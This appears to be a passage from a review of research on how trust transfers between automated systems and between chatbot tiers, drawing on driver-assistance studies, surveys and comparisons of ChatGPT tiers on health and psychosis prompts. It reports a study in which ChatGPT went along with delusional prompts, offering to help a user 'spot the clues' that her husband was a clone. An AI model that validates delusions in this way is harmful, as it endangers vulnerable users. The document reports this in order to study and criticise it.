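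Super Cruise permits hands-off driving, so the extra hands-off time is a sign of confidence, not misuse. Slow reactions when the system hands back control would be more worrying. At one point on the route, the system did this without warning. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of branding on reaction time, although 23% of AutonoDrive drivers took more than five seconds to respond, compared with 6% of DriveAssist drivers. The test was weak because the researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel.

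The 42% and 11% in the last row of the table are the shares of drivers who thought the name oversold the system. Fortune mistakenly reported them as the shares who overestimated it. The AutonoDrive group overestimated the system more, even though many of its members had noticed that the name was misleading.

Driving the car did not correct these beliefs. After about half an hour on the road, the groups differed on only three of the eight collision situations, but this was because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident. Before the drive, 27% of them wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve if they had set its speed too high, and afterwards 62% did. The motorway was quiet, the weather was dry, and drivers seldom saw the system reach its limits.

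Singer and Jenness contrast this with a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which drivers given a false description of adaptive cruise control came to understand it more accurately over three drives. In a later road study, the same researchers and two colleagues found that drivers gradually forgot limitations they had read about but never encountered.

The AAA Foundation's experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the name alone, because the researchers changed the name, pictures, wording and presenter's manner together. But customers see a similar combination in a brand's marketing. A carmaker that promotes its best package with videos of relaxed, hands-free drivers might also raise expectations of its cheaper packages. The experiment could not test this because every participant drove the same system.

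### Several aids, one of them faulty

Experiments with several automated aids are closer to the case of tiers, because each participant uses both good and bad ones. Keller and Rice tested 36 people with two gauges, each with an aid that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. The participants also had to keep up a tracking task. They seemed to form a single estimate of reliability for both aids.

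With only two gauges, one bad aid is half the system, so it might be reasonable to distrust the whole. Rice and colleagues describe follow-up experiments in which the faulty aid was a smaller share of the system. One used four gauges with a single unreliable aid, and another used eight gauges with one aid that was right 70% of the time. Participants still trusted the reliable aids less. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did. A chatbot's wrong answer is more like a missed fault, so distrust may spread less readily between chatbot tiers than between gauges.

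Rice and colleagues also ran two online experiments with imagined failures. In one, 94 Americans imagined being on a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in the masks and also in the autopilot, flaps and landing gear. In the other, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and a faulty low-fuel light reduced trust in the car's cruise control and brakes. Of about a dozen personal characteristics, only how negatively people felt about automation failures in general predicted how far trust fell.

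These experiments recorded participants' opinions about a story, not their behaviour. The participants' reaction may also have been sensible, since one company maintains every part of a rental car, and a broken fuel light is some evidence that the brakes are poorly maintained too. In an experiment on tiers, researchers would need to establish how similar the tiers are before they could call a loss of trust excessive.

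Making the parts of a system look different has not reliably kept people's trust in them separate. Lopez and colleagues review an experiment in which feedback on each component's performance helped people tell the components apart, but one bad component still lowered trust in the others. In another experiment, participants' distrust spread among four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape just as it did among four similar drones. On this evidence, giving each chatbot tier a different label or colour might not be enough to keep trust in the tiers separate.

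Lopez and colleagues then tried giving each part its own voice. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or with a voice assistant. For half the students, one assistant ran all four rooms. For the others, each room had an assistant with its own name and voice. The assistants made no mistakes for the first 12 rounds. Over the next 48, the living room's lighting worked only 60% of the time, while the lighting in the other rooms always worked.

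Trust in the living room fell by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale in both groups. Trust in the other rooms barely changed with four voices but rose from about 46 to 65 with one. The researchers had expected one faulty room to affect trust in the rest, but earlier experiments had mostly found that it lowered that trust. Here the reliable rooms seem to have benefited from comparison with the faulty one.

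Neither version of system-wide trust described earlier predicts such a rise. If the same thing happened with tiers, a poor free tier might make the paid tier look more reliable, which would suit a company that wants people to upgrade. The added trust would not necessarily be a mistake, since the other rooms were in fact perfect and the students who heard one voice ended up closer to the truth than those who heard four.

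The evidence on behaviour is less clear. Students who heard one voice increased their use of the assistant in the reliable rooms from about 34% of the time to about 51%, while students who heard four voices stayed at about 35%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with 41 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Each assistant also announced its own failures, which chatbots seldom do.

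Length of experience may matter more than design. Most of these experiments lasted about an hour and used people who were new to the system. Lopez and colleagues note that three studies that ran over several days are among the few in which people judged each component separately. Two of them, by John Lee and Neville Moray in the 1990s, used a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, and a fault in one subsystem did not change people's trust in the others. Someone who has used both a free and a paid chatbot for a year, and can see which one they are using, may therefore be better at judging them separately than a student who first used four assistants that morning.

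Nearly all these studies test whether a failure in one part reduces trust in the parts that still work. The single estimate that Keller and Rice found is the main sign that trust might also spread from a good paid tier to a weak free one, and it gives little support to a claim about chatbots.

### From one algorithm to another

People also generalise between systems they have never used. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants in total. In the first, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose hours of home care the state had cut from 56 a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.32 for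 the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

The researchers attributed the difference to a belief that algorithms are much alike. In a second experiment, participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people are, and this belief statistically accounted for the stronger generalisation. Knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no difference. The effect also appeared among participants who worked or had trained in technology.

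Another experiment tested the explanation directly by telling some participants that different states' algorithms came from different contractors and had very little in common. These participants rated the second algorithm's chance of error at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among people who had not been told this, and their rating no longer differed significantly from the rating for a person. This suggests that saying how the models in two tiers differ could limit the spread of distrust. OpenAI presents Sol, Terra and Luna as one family, which could have the opposite effect, though nobody has tested this.

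A later experiment asked participants to rate how likely a second algorithm, person or brand was to err after the first had failed. The average rating was 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. The brand condition concerned two separate brands, so these ratings don't show that brands matter less than algorithms. Tiers of one chatbot share a brand and are all algorithms, a combination that the experiment did not include.

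Longoni and colleagues compared algorithms with people, and every participant read about a failure. The results therefore show that distrust spreads more widely between algorithms than between people, but not how much the story lowered trust. The participants also only read about the systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment in which people used several algorithms. After one did badly at a prediction task, they were less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms, which the paper calls a "one bad apple" effect. If distrust can spread between unrelated algorithms, a failure in a free chatbot could plausibly reduce trust in the paid version.

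### Labels on language models

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) is the experiment closest to the case of tiered products. It varied the tier of the language model that participants used and, separately, what they heard about it, so some expected a better model than they got and others a worse one. Participants used the model to write outreach messages, invent acronyms and make images.

Better models led to better work, but descriptions made no detectable difference. In a regression on standardised scores, the coefficient was 0.44 for tier (p = 0.0006) and 0.14 for the description (p = 0.28). The better models' advantage appeared in the two writing tasks but not in images, which the same underlying model produced for everyone. But users' evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance.

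Setting the description aside, tier accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the quality of the work. One person doing one task could hardly tell from the result which tier they had, because so many other things affect it, including their own skill. They would have to rely on the name or description, which did change the ratings. This is good evidence that a "premium" label could make a weaker model seem better than it is. It doesn't show whether trust transfers between tiers, because testing that would require following people from one tier to another.

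A label can also raise expectations even when the product is no better. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested this with a computer mouse and Fitts' law, a formula that predicts how long people take to hit a target from its size and distance. Describing the technology as AI made people expect to perform better, but their performance did not improve. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which players enjoyed a game more after hearing that it had an adaptive AI, although it had none. Labels thus seem to affect what people expect and sometimes how they feel about using a product, but have much less effect on what they achieve.

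Language models respond to labels too. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge texts under true names, false names and no names. The models scored a text 8 to 10 percentage points higher for informativeness when it falsely carried their own name. The names were those of rival brands and no people took part, so the result is weak evidence about users. Still, anyone who compares tiers with an automated judge has a reason to hide the names.

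### From one answer to other tasks

Even within one model, people have to guess from a few answers what else it can do. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) argues that they judge by human standards of difficulty, so they treat an AI's failure at a task people find easy, or its success at one people find hard, as strong evidence of its overall ability. If so, news that a company's best model has passed a difficult exam should make people expect it to answer simpler questions correctly, and one mistake in basic arithmetic could make them distrust a free tier on every other task. Both conclusions may be wrong, because tasks that are harder for people are not necessarily harder for a model.

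In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses on a larger scale. They collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing whether a model had got one question right and then judging how it would do on another. The questions covered 79 tasks from two standard collections of tests. People generalised in consistent ways, so the researchers could train software to predict their judgements. They then used those predictions to estimate how well various models would do on the questions people would choose to give them.

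More capable models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse than weaker ones on those questions, especially where mistakes had serious consequences. To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so a model is worth using only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. People trust a weak model with 20 questions out of 100, and it gets 19 right, for a net gain of 10 points. They trust a stronger model with 70 questions, and it gets 62 right, for a net loss of 10. The stronger model may do at least as well on every one of the 100 questions, but people end up worse off because, after seeing it succeed, they use it on questions where it is not reliable enough.

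GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models make fewer such mistakes, so the result may not hold for them. The mechanism could still work against people who pay for a better tier, if they stop checking its answers sooner than its reliability justifies. Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from one question to another. Someone who moves from a paid model to a free one may also generalise from one model to the other, and can be wrong in either generalisation.

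## Surveys and usage records: what users believe and choose

Drivers in the AAA Foundation's experiment had about half an hour to get used to Super Cruise. Many owners seem not to know much better what their cars can do, even though they have months or years to learn.

### Owners who treat driver assistance as self-driving

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a phone and online survey of about 600 people for IIHS, the insurers' research body. All of them regularly used one of three Level 2 systems.

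| System | People surveyed | Comfortable treating it as self-driving | Allows hands-off driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise (General Motors) | 200 | 53% | Yes |
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 202 | 42% | No |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan and Infiniti) | 202 | 12% | No |

Some owners might have used "self-driving" to mean only that the car steers itself. But in the 2022 version of the study, Mueller and colleagues described the same answers as comfort with letting the system drive without having to watch the road, which is unsafe with all three systems.

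Names alone cannot explain these results. In the IIHS telephone survey, more people expected hands-off driving to be safe with "Autopilot" than with "Super Cruise", yet among owners Super Cruise had the highest share. The order of the top two is uncertain because they were only 11 points apart, and with groups of 200, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more about one time in 20. The 30-point gap between Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist is much too large to be chance.

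IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that design and advertising contributed. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. Owners who are allowed to let go of the wheel may see looking away from the road as a small further step. ProPILOT Assist requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel nearly all the time, which reminds them that they are still driving.

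The owners also differed in age and gender. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Both groups were mostly male, but the ProPILOT Assist group was fairly evenly split between men and women. Someone who already believes that cars can drive themselves is probably more likely to buy one with Super Cruise, so the belief may have come before the purchase.

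David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called the respondents "early adopters". People who buy such a system later, or get it as standard equipment, may be less enthusiastic about it but also know less about its limits. The 53% figure does not necessarily hold for everyone who drives a car with Super Cruise today.

Users who felt comfortable looking away did not necessarily do it, but some of the survey's other answers are better evidence of what drivers did. Around 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Both systems lock drivers out in this way when they keep ignoring warnings. Some of these owners had confused a lockout with a brief suspension, so the true figure is lower, but a fair number had probably stopped paying attention for long enough to trigger a lockout. Many also reported having to take over suddenly when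 the system did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been.

### Telling assistance from autonomy

Mueller and colleagues compared systems from different carmakers, so their results cannot show whether trusting one package leads people to trust another from the same company. A survey by the market research company J.D. Power (2021) is slightly more relevant because it covered both driver assistance and full automation.

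In June and July 2021 the company asked 4,000 American vehicle owners to choose the correct description of a fully automated, self-driving vehicle from seven options. Two of the seven were correct, and 37% of owners chose one of them, compared with the 29% expected from random guessing. Most owners (55%) chose a description of driver assistance. Owners who rated their own knowledge of automated vehicles more highly were right slightly less often (32%).

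In a J.D. Power survey, 19% of respondents wrongly thought that fully automated cars were already on sale. The most common word that came to mind was "Tesla". Among Tesla owners, the figure was only 16%, although Tesla was then selling a package with "Full Self-Driving" in its name. Some owners may have learned what the car could not do by using it.

In the survey, respondents whose own car had active driver assistance were more comfortable with full automation, which looks like trust transfer. Of these respondents, 47% were very or extremely comfortable with a fully automated vehicle carrying goods, compared with 31% of all respondents. For riding in such a vehicle when too old or injured to drive, the figures were 45% and 27%. Good experiences with a Level 2 system could have made people more confident about Level 4. But people who like automation are also more likely to buy a car that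 has some, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

People who want driver assistance do not always accept autonomous driving. In J.D. Power's *Mobility Confidence Index Study* (2024), 39% of parents of teenage drivers wanted driver assistance in the family car for safety, but only 26% were comfortable with their teenager riding in a robotaxi.

### Whether chatbot users know what they are using

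Chatbot users can find it hard to tell which model they are using, particularly when it changes during a conversation. In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. About half, 1,032 people, had used an AI service in the past week, and Ipsos asked them how often they ran into various limits.

| Experience | Never | At least once or twice a month | Not sure |
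|---|---|---|---|
| Had to wait before sending more messages | 52% | 34% | 13% |
| Got a prompt to upgrade to a paid plan | 48% | 39% | 12% |
| Switched to a less capable or slower version | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Some other usage limit | 53% | 26% | 20% |

Only about one user in eight was unsure whether they had seen a request to wait or upgrade, which appears on the screen. Twice as many were unsure whether they had been switched to another version. Some people are vague in any survey, but the difference suggests that many users cannot tell when they are switched. The 57% who answered "never" may include others who were switched and did not notice. Most of that 57% could still be right, because 62% of users did only one or two quick tasks even on their busiest day, which would seldom use up an allowance.

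The wording of the survey question makes the result ambiguous. In ChatGPT the slower model is usually the stronger one, so a person whose prompt went to a reasoning model could truthfully have reported a switch to a "slower version".

Many people with access to a paid subscription were unsure which plan they had: 30% for ChatGPT, 34% for Microsoft Copilot and 43% for Google Gemini. These groups were small (165, 314 and 122 people, respectively). Employers or schools paid for many of the subscriptions, but the plans Ipsos listed by name were mainly ones that individuals buy. Someone with a company account might therefore have answered "not sure" because the right plan was missing from the list.

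The Copilot answers suggest that some people who named a plan got it wrong. About two-thirds of those with access had it through an employer or school, yet 31% said they had Microsoft 365 Premium and 30% said Personal, both consumer plans. People could choose more than one plan, so the two figures may overlap, but it seems unlikely that all these answers were correct.

A brand can also reach people through several products. Of the 264 people who had used Gemini in the past week, 47% had seen an AI-generated summary in Google Search, and 39% had typed a question into the Gemini app or website. Someone who judges Gemini by a poor search summary may be judging a different model from the one that answers in the app.

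Researchers cannot always find out which model they are testing. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots through their public websites with questions about a wrist injury. ChatGPT and Gemini displayed a version name. Copilot and Perplexity did not consistently identify the model behind each answer, and the researchers could not verify it independently. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026) used free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in March and April 2026 and recorded a model name for every answer, so users of those three services can find the name if they look for it.

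A label only helps people who know what it means. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its text chat. When asked, voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. Willison thought many people would assume the voice model was the most advanced one because it could hold a spoken conversation.

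### How often people choose a stronger model

Users who know they can choose another model do not always do so. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) covers 116 students and employees who had used both ChatGPT and their university's own chatbot. While 78% knew that they could change the model in the university's chatbot, only 41% had switched from the default, GPT-4o. University members who volunteer for a study about chatbots are probably better informed than most users.

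The figures Altman gave after the launch of GPT-5 show much less switching. Before the launch, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day. Those shares better reflect what people chose, because users then had to pick a reasoning model themselves. The higher shares after the launch include questions that the router sent to a reasoning model automatically, so they are weak evidence that users had become more interested in reasoning models.

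Daily figures also make occasional use look rarer than it is. If every Plus subscriber had used a reasoning model exactly once a fortnight, the daily share would still have been about 7%. Use was probably more uneven, with a few people using reasoning models constantly and many never using them, but Altman's numbers don't show whether it was.

LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Increasing Rate Limits for Reasoning* (2025) reproduces a separate post in which Altman promised to change ChatGPT's interface "to indicate which model is working". Until that change, users would have had trouble learning from experience which model was better at which tasks.

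People may also stay with a fast model because they like it. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had added an "Answer now" button, which cuts the model's reasoning short. The site also claimed that most users do not know different models exist, but gave no figures. Reasoning models would see low use whether people found them too slow or did not know about them, but a clearer label would help only the people who did not know.

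Most users stayed with the default even when the alternative had devoted fans. In *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* (January 2026), OpenAI justified withdrawing GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because by then OpenAI offered it only on paid plans. If a tenth of users paid, about 1% of paying users would have chosen it each day.

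OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* reports that the typical "power user" uses seven times as much reasoning as the typical user, measured in the tokens a model spends working through a problem. Harder questions use more tokens, so the gap reflects what people ask as well as which settings they choose.

### Free users who underrate the strongest models

If most people stay with the default model, they will judge what AI can do by that model, and free users may come to believe that the best models are as limited as their own.

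In December 2023, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, described asking audiences which version of ChatGPT they had used (quoted in Willison, 2023). Almost everyone had used the free version, but almost nobody had used GPT-4, then the paid model. He increasingly thought that by giving away the weaker model, OpenAI was causing people to miss why AI mattered so much to those who used the stronger one.

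Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla and a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in the post that prompted Willison's remark about voice mode. He wrote that free voice mode could fumble very simple questions, while OpenAI's best paid programming agent could spend an hour restructuring a large body of code, or find and exploit security holes. He thought the fastest progress had come in technical work, partly because software can check the results during training. If he is right, paying for a better tier would not be enough to correct someone's impression, because a subscriber who asks only for recipes and travel advice might see little difference.

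This kind of undertrust affects how people judge risks. A person who has watched a chatbot fail at an easy question may dismiss a warning that another model from the same company could help someone break into a hospital's computers. Their low opinion of the chatbot makes them cautious about relying on it, but it could also lead them to underestimate what other people might do with a stronger model.

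Some claims about the gap are too strong. QOSHE's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026), a February column, argues that the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude are fine. Extracts carried by Briefly include the claim it was answering, that the free version is "over a year behind" what subscribers get. That was about right for voice mode. For text chat it was wrong by release date, because GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's free default, was then only about two months old. However, GPT-5.2 Instant was neither the flagship nor a reasoning model, and it may have been further behind on difficult tasks than its age suggests.

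The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, gave an explanation less flattering to OpenAI. He argued that if people use ChatGPT only a couple of times a week and can't think of a use for it on an average day, it hasn't changed their lives, and that talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid that conclusion. Even if Evans is right about how useful chatbots are to most people, Mollick and Karpathy could also be right about what the best models can do, and a model that can find security holes is dangerous even if most customers have no use for that ability.

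Nobody seems to have measured this undertrust directly, by asking free and paid users what the strongest models can do and checking their answers against test results. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that proficient users had a higher opinion of AI's capabilities than casual users did. This fits the argument, but the study grouped people by how they used AI, not by tier. Using AI more may raise people's opinion of it, but enthusiasm may also lead them to use it more.

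*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) does separate paying users from others. Its participants predicted what an AI would choose in nine economic problems, such as how to divide money with a stranger. There was little visible difference between paying users' predictions and other people's. Of 18 estimates of the difference, only two were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. But predicting whether a model would be generous differs from predicting whether it could break into a network, so the result is only a weak reason to doubt Mollick and Karpathy.

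Comparing free and paid users is also difficult because people choose their tier, or an employer chooses it for them. In Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), based on the March survey, 38% of employed people on free tiers used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 76% of those whose employer paid. If paying users had a higher opinion of AI, their jobs might explain it just as well as the models they use.

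Researchers also cannot rely on people's accounts of their own habits. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people said they would use AI for various tasks with how often people did. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% used it when given the task. A better study would give paid subscriptions to a random half of a group of free users, record which models they used, and, a few months later, ask everyone to predict how well the strongest model would do on a set of tasks.

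## Side-by-side tests of chatbot tiers

People's tendency to carry trust from one tier to another matters more if the tiers behave very differently. Researchers can test for differences directly by giving each tier the same prompts, but they seem to have done this rarely, and mostly with ChatGPT and health questions.

### Replies to signs of psychosis

The most careful comparison is *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, JAMA Psychiatry, March 2026). The researchers wrote 79 statements that someone with psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality, might type into ChatGPT. The statements covered five kinds of symptom from a standard clinical interview: delusions, paranoia, grandiose ideas, hallucinations and disorganised speech. Each statement had a control of similar length and structure without the psychotic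 content. In one pair, a woman suspected that a clone had replaced her husband, while in the control she wanted to confront him about a possible affair.

On 28 and 29 August 2025 the researchers entered all 158 prompts once into each of three versions of ChatGPT, in separate sessions, which gave 474 replies. The versions were GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users; GPT-4o, the previous paid default; and "Free", which the researchers used without a subscription or an account. Two clinicians rated each reply 0 (completely appropriate), 1 (somewhat appropriate) or 2 (completely inappropriate), without knowing which version had produced it. According to the notes to Shen and colleagues' published data, the final score was the midpoint of the two ratings, rounded down. When the ratings differed by one point, ChatGPT therefore received the more favourable one.

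The Washington Times (2026) printed part of ChatGPT's reply to the woman with the supposed clone. ChatGPT called the situation intense and offered to help her "spot the clues". It responded with ordinary sympathy to the woman who suspected an affair.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic prompts than on the controls. The researchers reported how much worse as odds ratios:

| Version | Odds ratio, psychotic against control prompts | 95% confidence interval |
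|---|---|---|
| Free | 43.37 | 18.44 to 112.80 |
| GPT-4o | 14.15 | 6.12 to 37.23 |
| GPT-5 Auto | 9.08 | 4.24 to 21.02 |

These figures come from a secondary analysis that examined each version separately. The main analysis, which compared the versions, gave 25.84 for the free version and an implied 8.53 for GPT-5 Auto. NEI's *Chatbots Reinforce Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, a summary for clinicians of the journal article, gives the same results as the earlier preprint, so the numbers do not seem to have changed before publication.

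The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of replies to control prompts were less than completely appropriate, which gives odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 25.84 gives odds of 1.36 for psychotic prompts on the free version, which is a chance of 58%. Multiplying them by 8.53 gives a chance of 31% on the paid version. On these assumptions, a psychotic prompt would be about 12 times as likely as a control prompt to get such a reply from the free version. The odds would be about 26 times as high, because odds grow faster than chances as an event becomes more common.

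The odds ratios of 25.84 and 8.53 each compare psychotic prompts with control prompts within one version. The free version's ratio is about three times the paid version's. The researchers reported the inverse, an interaction term of 0.33 with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.68, so the true multiple is probably between 1.5 and 6. In the invented example, the free version would give a poor reply to a psychotic prompt a little less than twice as often as the paid one.

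Some press reports made the gap seem much wider than it was. The headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, suggests that the free version was 26 times worse than the paid one, though Dolan explains the comparison correctly in the article. The Washington Times applied the free version's figure of 26 to ChatGPT overall.

The threefold gap is an indirect comparison because it is a ratio of two odds ratios. If the paid version had answered the control prompts slightly worse than the free version did, its odds ratio would have been lower even if it handled psychosis no better. This probably accounts for little of the gap, since the clinicians rated most replies to control prompts as completely appropriate. But when poor replies to controls are rare, a few of them can change an odds ratio considerably, which is also why the confidence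 intervals are so wide.

Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University and one of the researchers, told Dolan that the study found no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and that, statistically, both gave inappropriate replies at the same rate. The study does not establish that the rates were the same. The estimates were 14.15 and 9.08, and with 79 pairs of prompts the study could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. The evidence for a difference between the free version and GPT-5 is stronger because the researchers tested it directly.

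It is less clear which free users the result describes. JAMA Network's press release, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, calls the free version the product "that most users interact with". Most ChatGPT users do not pay; Jutla cited 900 million users and 50 million subscribers. But many free users log in, and in August 2025 those with accounts had GPT-5's router, at least until they reached a usage limit. The researchers tested the version of ChatGPT available without an account and did not establish which model was answering. The gap could have been smaller for free users with accounts.

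On 3 October 2025, about five weeks after the tests, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to handle distress better, and it has since replaced that model several times. The result is therefore weak evidence about the free plan today, though it is good evidence that two tiers of one chatbot differed on a serious matter at the time. That difference still matters for how people should think about tiers because, according to the press release, people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor and so to use the free version.

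Jutla thought the study might understate the problem because each test was one prompt and one reply, while many reported cases involved very long conversations. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested five models with the same escalating delusional conversation, cut off at three different lengths. Human raters found high risk and low safety in GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. Google had launched Gemini 3 Pro as its most capable model, while Grok 4.1 Fast was a cheap one, so price was a poor guide to safety across companies.

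### A bias score on which paid models look worse

*AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. On 5 March 2026, Sebastian Scherr, a communication researcher at the University of Augsburg, put health questions to three OpenAI models on 11 topics, such as sleep, acne and diabetes. Each question had a plain form and one that mentioned a social media influencer. Scherr ran each form 20 times on each model, for 1,320 answers in all. He concluded that more capable tiers wrote longer and more readable answers that were also colder and more biased.

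Part of this rests on a mistake about the tiers. Scherr treated GPT-4o as the free model until 13 February 2026, but free users had been on GPT-5.2 Instant since December, and by January OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to subscribers. The useful comparison is between his other two models. GPT-5.2-chat was the developers' version of GPT-5.2 Instant, the free default, and GPT-5.2-thinking was the reasoning model he used for the paid tier. The reasoning model wrote 423 words on average and the free default 305, and the two were about equally easy to read.

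GPT-5.2-thinking also scored higher than GPT-5.2-chat on all six of Scherr's bias measures, so that finding still holds after the correction. But the measures are doubtful. Scherr used a small language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Given an answer about acne and a label such as "religion bias", such a model returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the label fits. The method is easy to use because the model needs no training on examples of biased text, but without that training, only a comparison with human judgement can show that the number measures bias, and Scherr did not make one.

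The scores give several reasons for doubt:

- The average for religion bias was 0.65 out of 1. It is hard to see how ordinary advice on sleep, exercise and blood sugar could contain that much of it.
- Answers that scored high on one kind of bias scored high on all the others. Within a topic, the correlations between the six scores ran from 0.86 to 0.98. Religion bias and a tendency to write at length are quite different faults, so the classifier was probably responding to some general feature of the text.
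- The model and the wording of the question together explained only 2.6% to 4.1% of the variation in the scores.

The classifier may not have processed the longer answers in full. Models of its type take in at most 512 tokens, and a 423-word answer containing web addresses would often exceed that. Scherr warned that the scores do not confirm that bias is present. A better test would have people mark biased passages in a sample of the answers without knowing which tier each came from, and then check whether the scores agree with their judgments.

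Scherr measured warmth by counting positive and negative words, and GPT-4o's answers scored as the most positive. But a cheerful answer to someone who feels depressed is not necessarily safer, and the clone reply was friendly too. He also cautioned that the study had little statistical power on this measure.

The claim that none of the 1,320 answers met the reading level recommended for patients appears to be wrong as well. That level is a score of about 60 to 80 on the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text, and Scherr reports a highest score of 70.21. Still, the average was 37, so hardly any answers can have been suitable for patients who find reading difficult.

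Scherr used OpenAI's API, which lets developers send requests directly to a model, while Shen and colleagues used the ChatGPT website. The API let Scherr choose the exact model, but he had to supply his own instructions, which asked for self-help strategies and three recommended websites in every answer. ChatGPT's users get OpenAI's instructions instead, and perhaps also a router, saved memories and extra safeguards. Shen and colleagues therefore saw what a visitor would see, but they could not be sure which model had produced it.

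A model can behave very differently in a test than it did in the original conversation. Stanford SPIRALS, a research project, fed harmful conversations, most of them originally with GPT-4o, back to that model, and it behaved much better the second time. The researchers expected some improvement because they had picked conversations that went badly, but they thought that missing instructions, missing memories from other chats or a different build of GPT-4o might also have contributed. A test through the API can therefore show how two models differ under the same conditions, but the gap between two plans in the app may be wider or narrower.

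### The gap on health questions during 2026

OpenAI's tests can be used to track one difference between tiers over several months. They use HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and HealthBench Professional, a version for tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. The company designed, ran and published these tests, so the results deserve some caution, but they cover free and paid models under the same rules, which few outside studies do.

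In June there seemed to be almost no gap between tiers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which was available to all free users, performed about as well as the company's best reasoning models on OpenAI's hardest health tests. A panel of physicians also rated the model's answers above those written by other physicians who had unlimited time and internet access.

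The parity lasted about three weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users in July. Free users stayed on the older model in ordinary chats, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT, which lets Americans connect their medical records, on both free and paid plans. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) called Sol the company's strongest model yet for health and added that the free model had matched the best ones "at the time of evaluation". A free user and a paying user could now connect the same records and get answers from models of different strength. The Decoder reported this under the headline *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay*.

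In August free users began to move to GPT-5.6 Luna, and OpenAI published scores for both tiers:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (earlier free model) | GPT-5.6 Luna (free) | GPT-5.6 Sol (paid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

Both tiers had improved since June, and there was again a gap between them. On HealthBench Professional, Sol scored 15.6 points higher than the old free model and 9.9 points higher than the new one, Luna, which therefore closed more than a third of the gap. On the general test, the gap was only 1.7 points. Someone asking about a sore throat might notice no difference, but a nurse using a free account to ask about a complicated case would probably get a noticeably weaker answer.

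Answer length does not explain the gap. Longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters above 2,000. Luna's answers averaged 2,920 characters and lost 2.7 points, and Sol's averaged 2,894 and lost 2.6. Without the deduction, Luna would have scored 46.8 and Sol 56.6, nearly the same gap.

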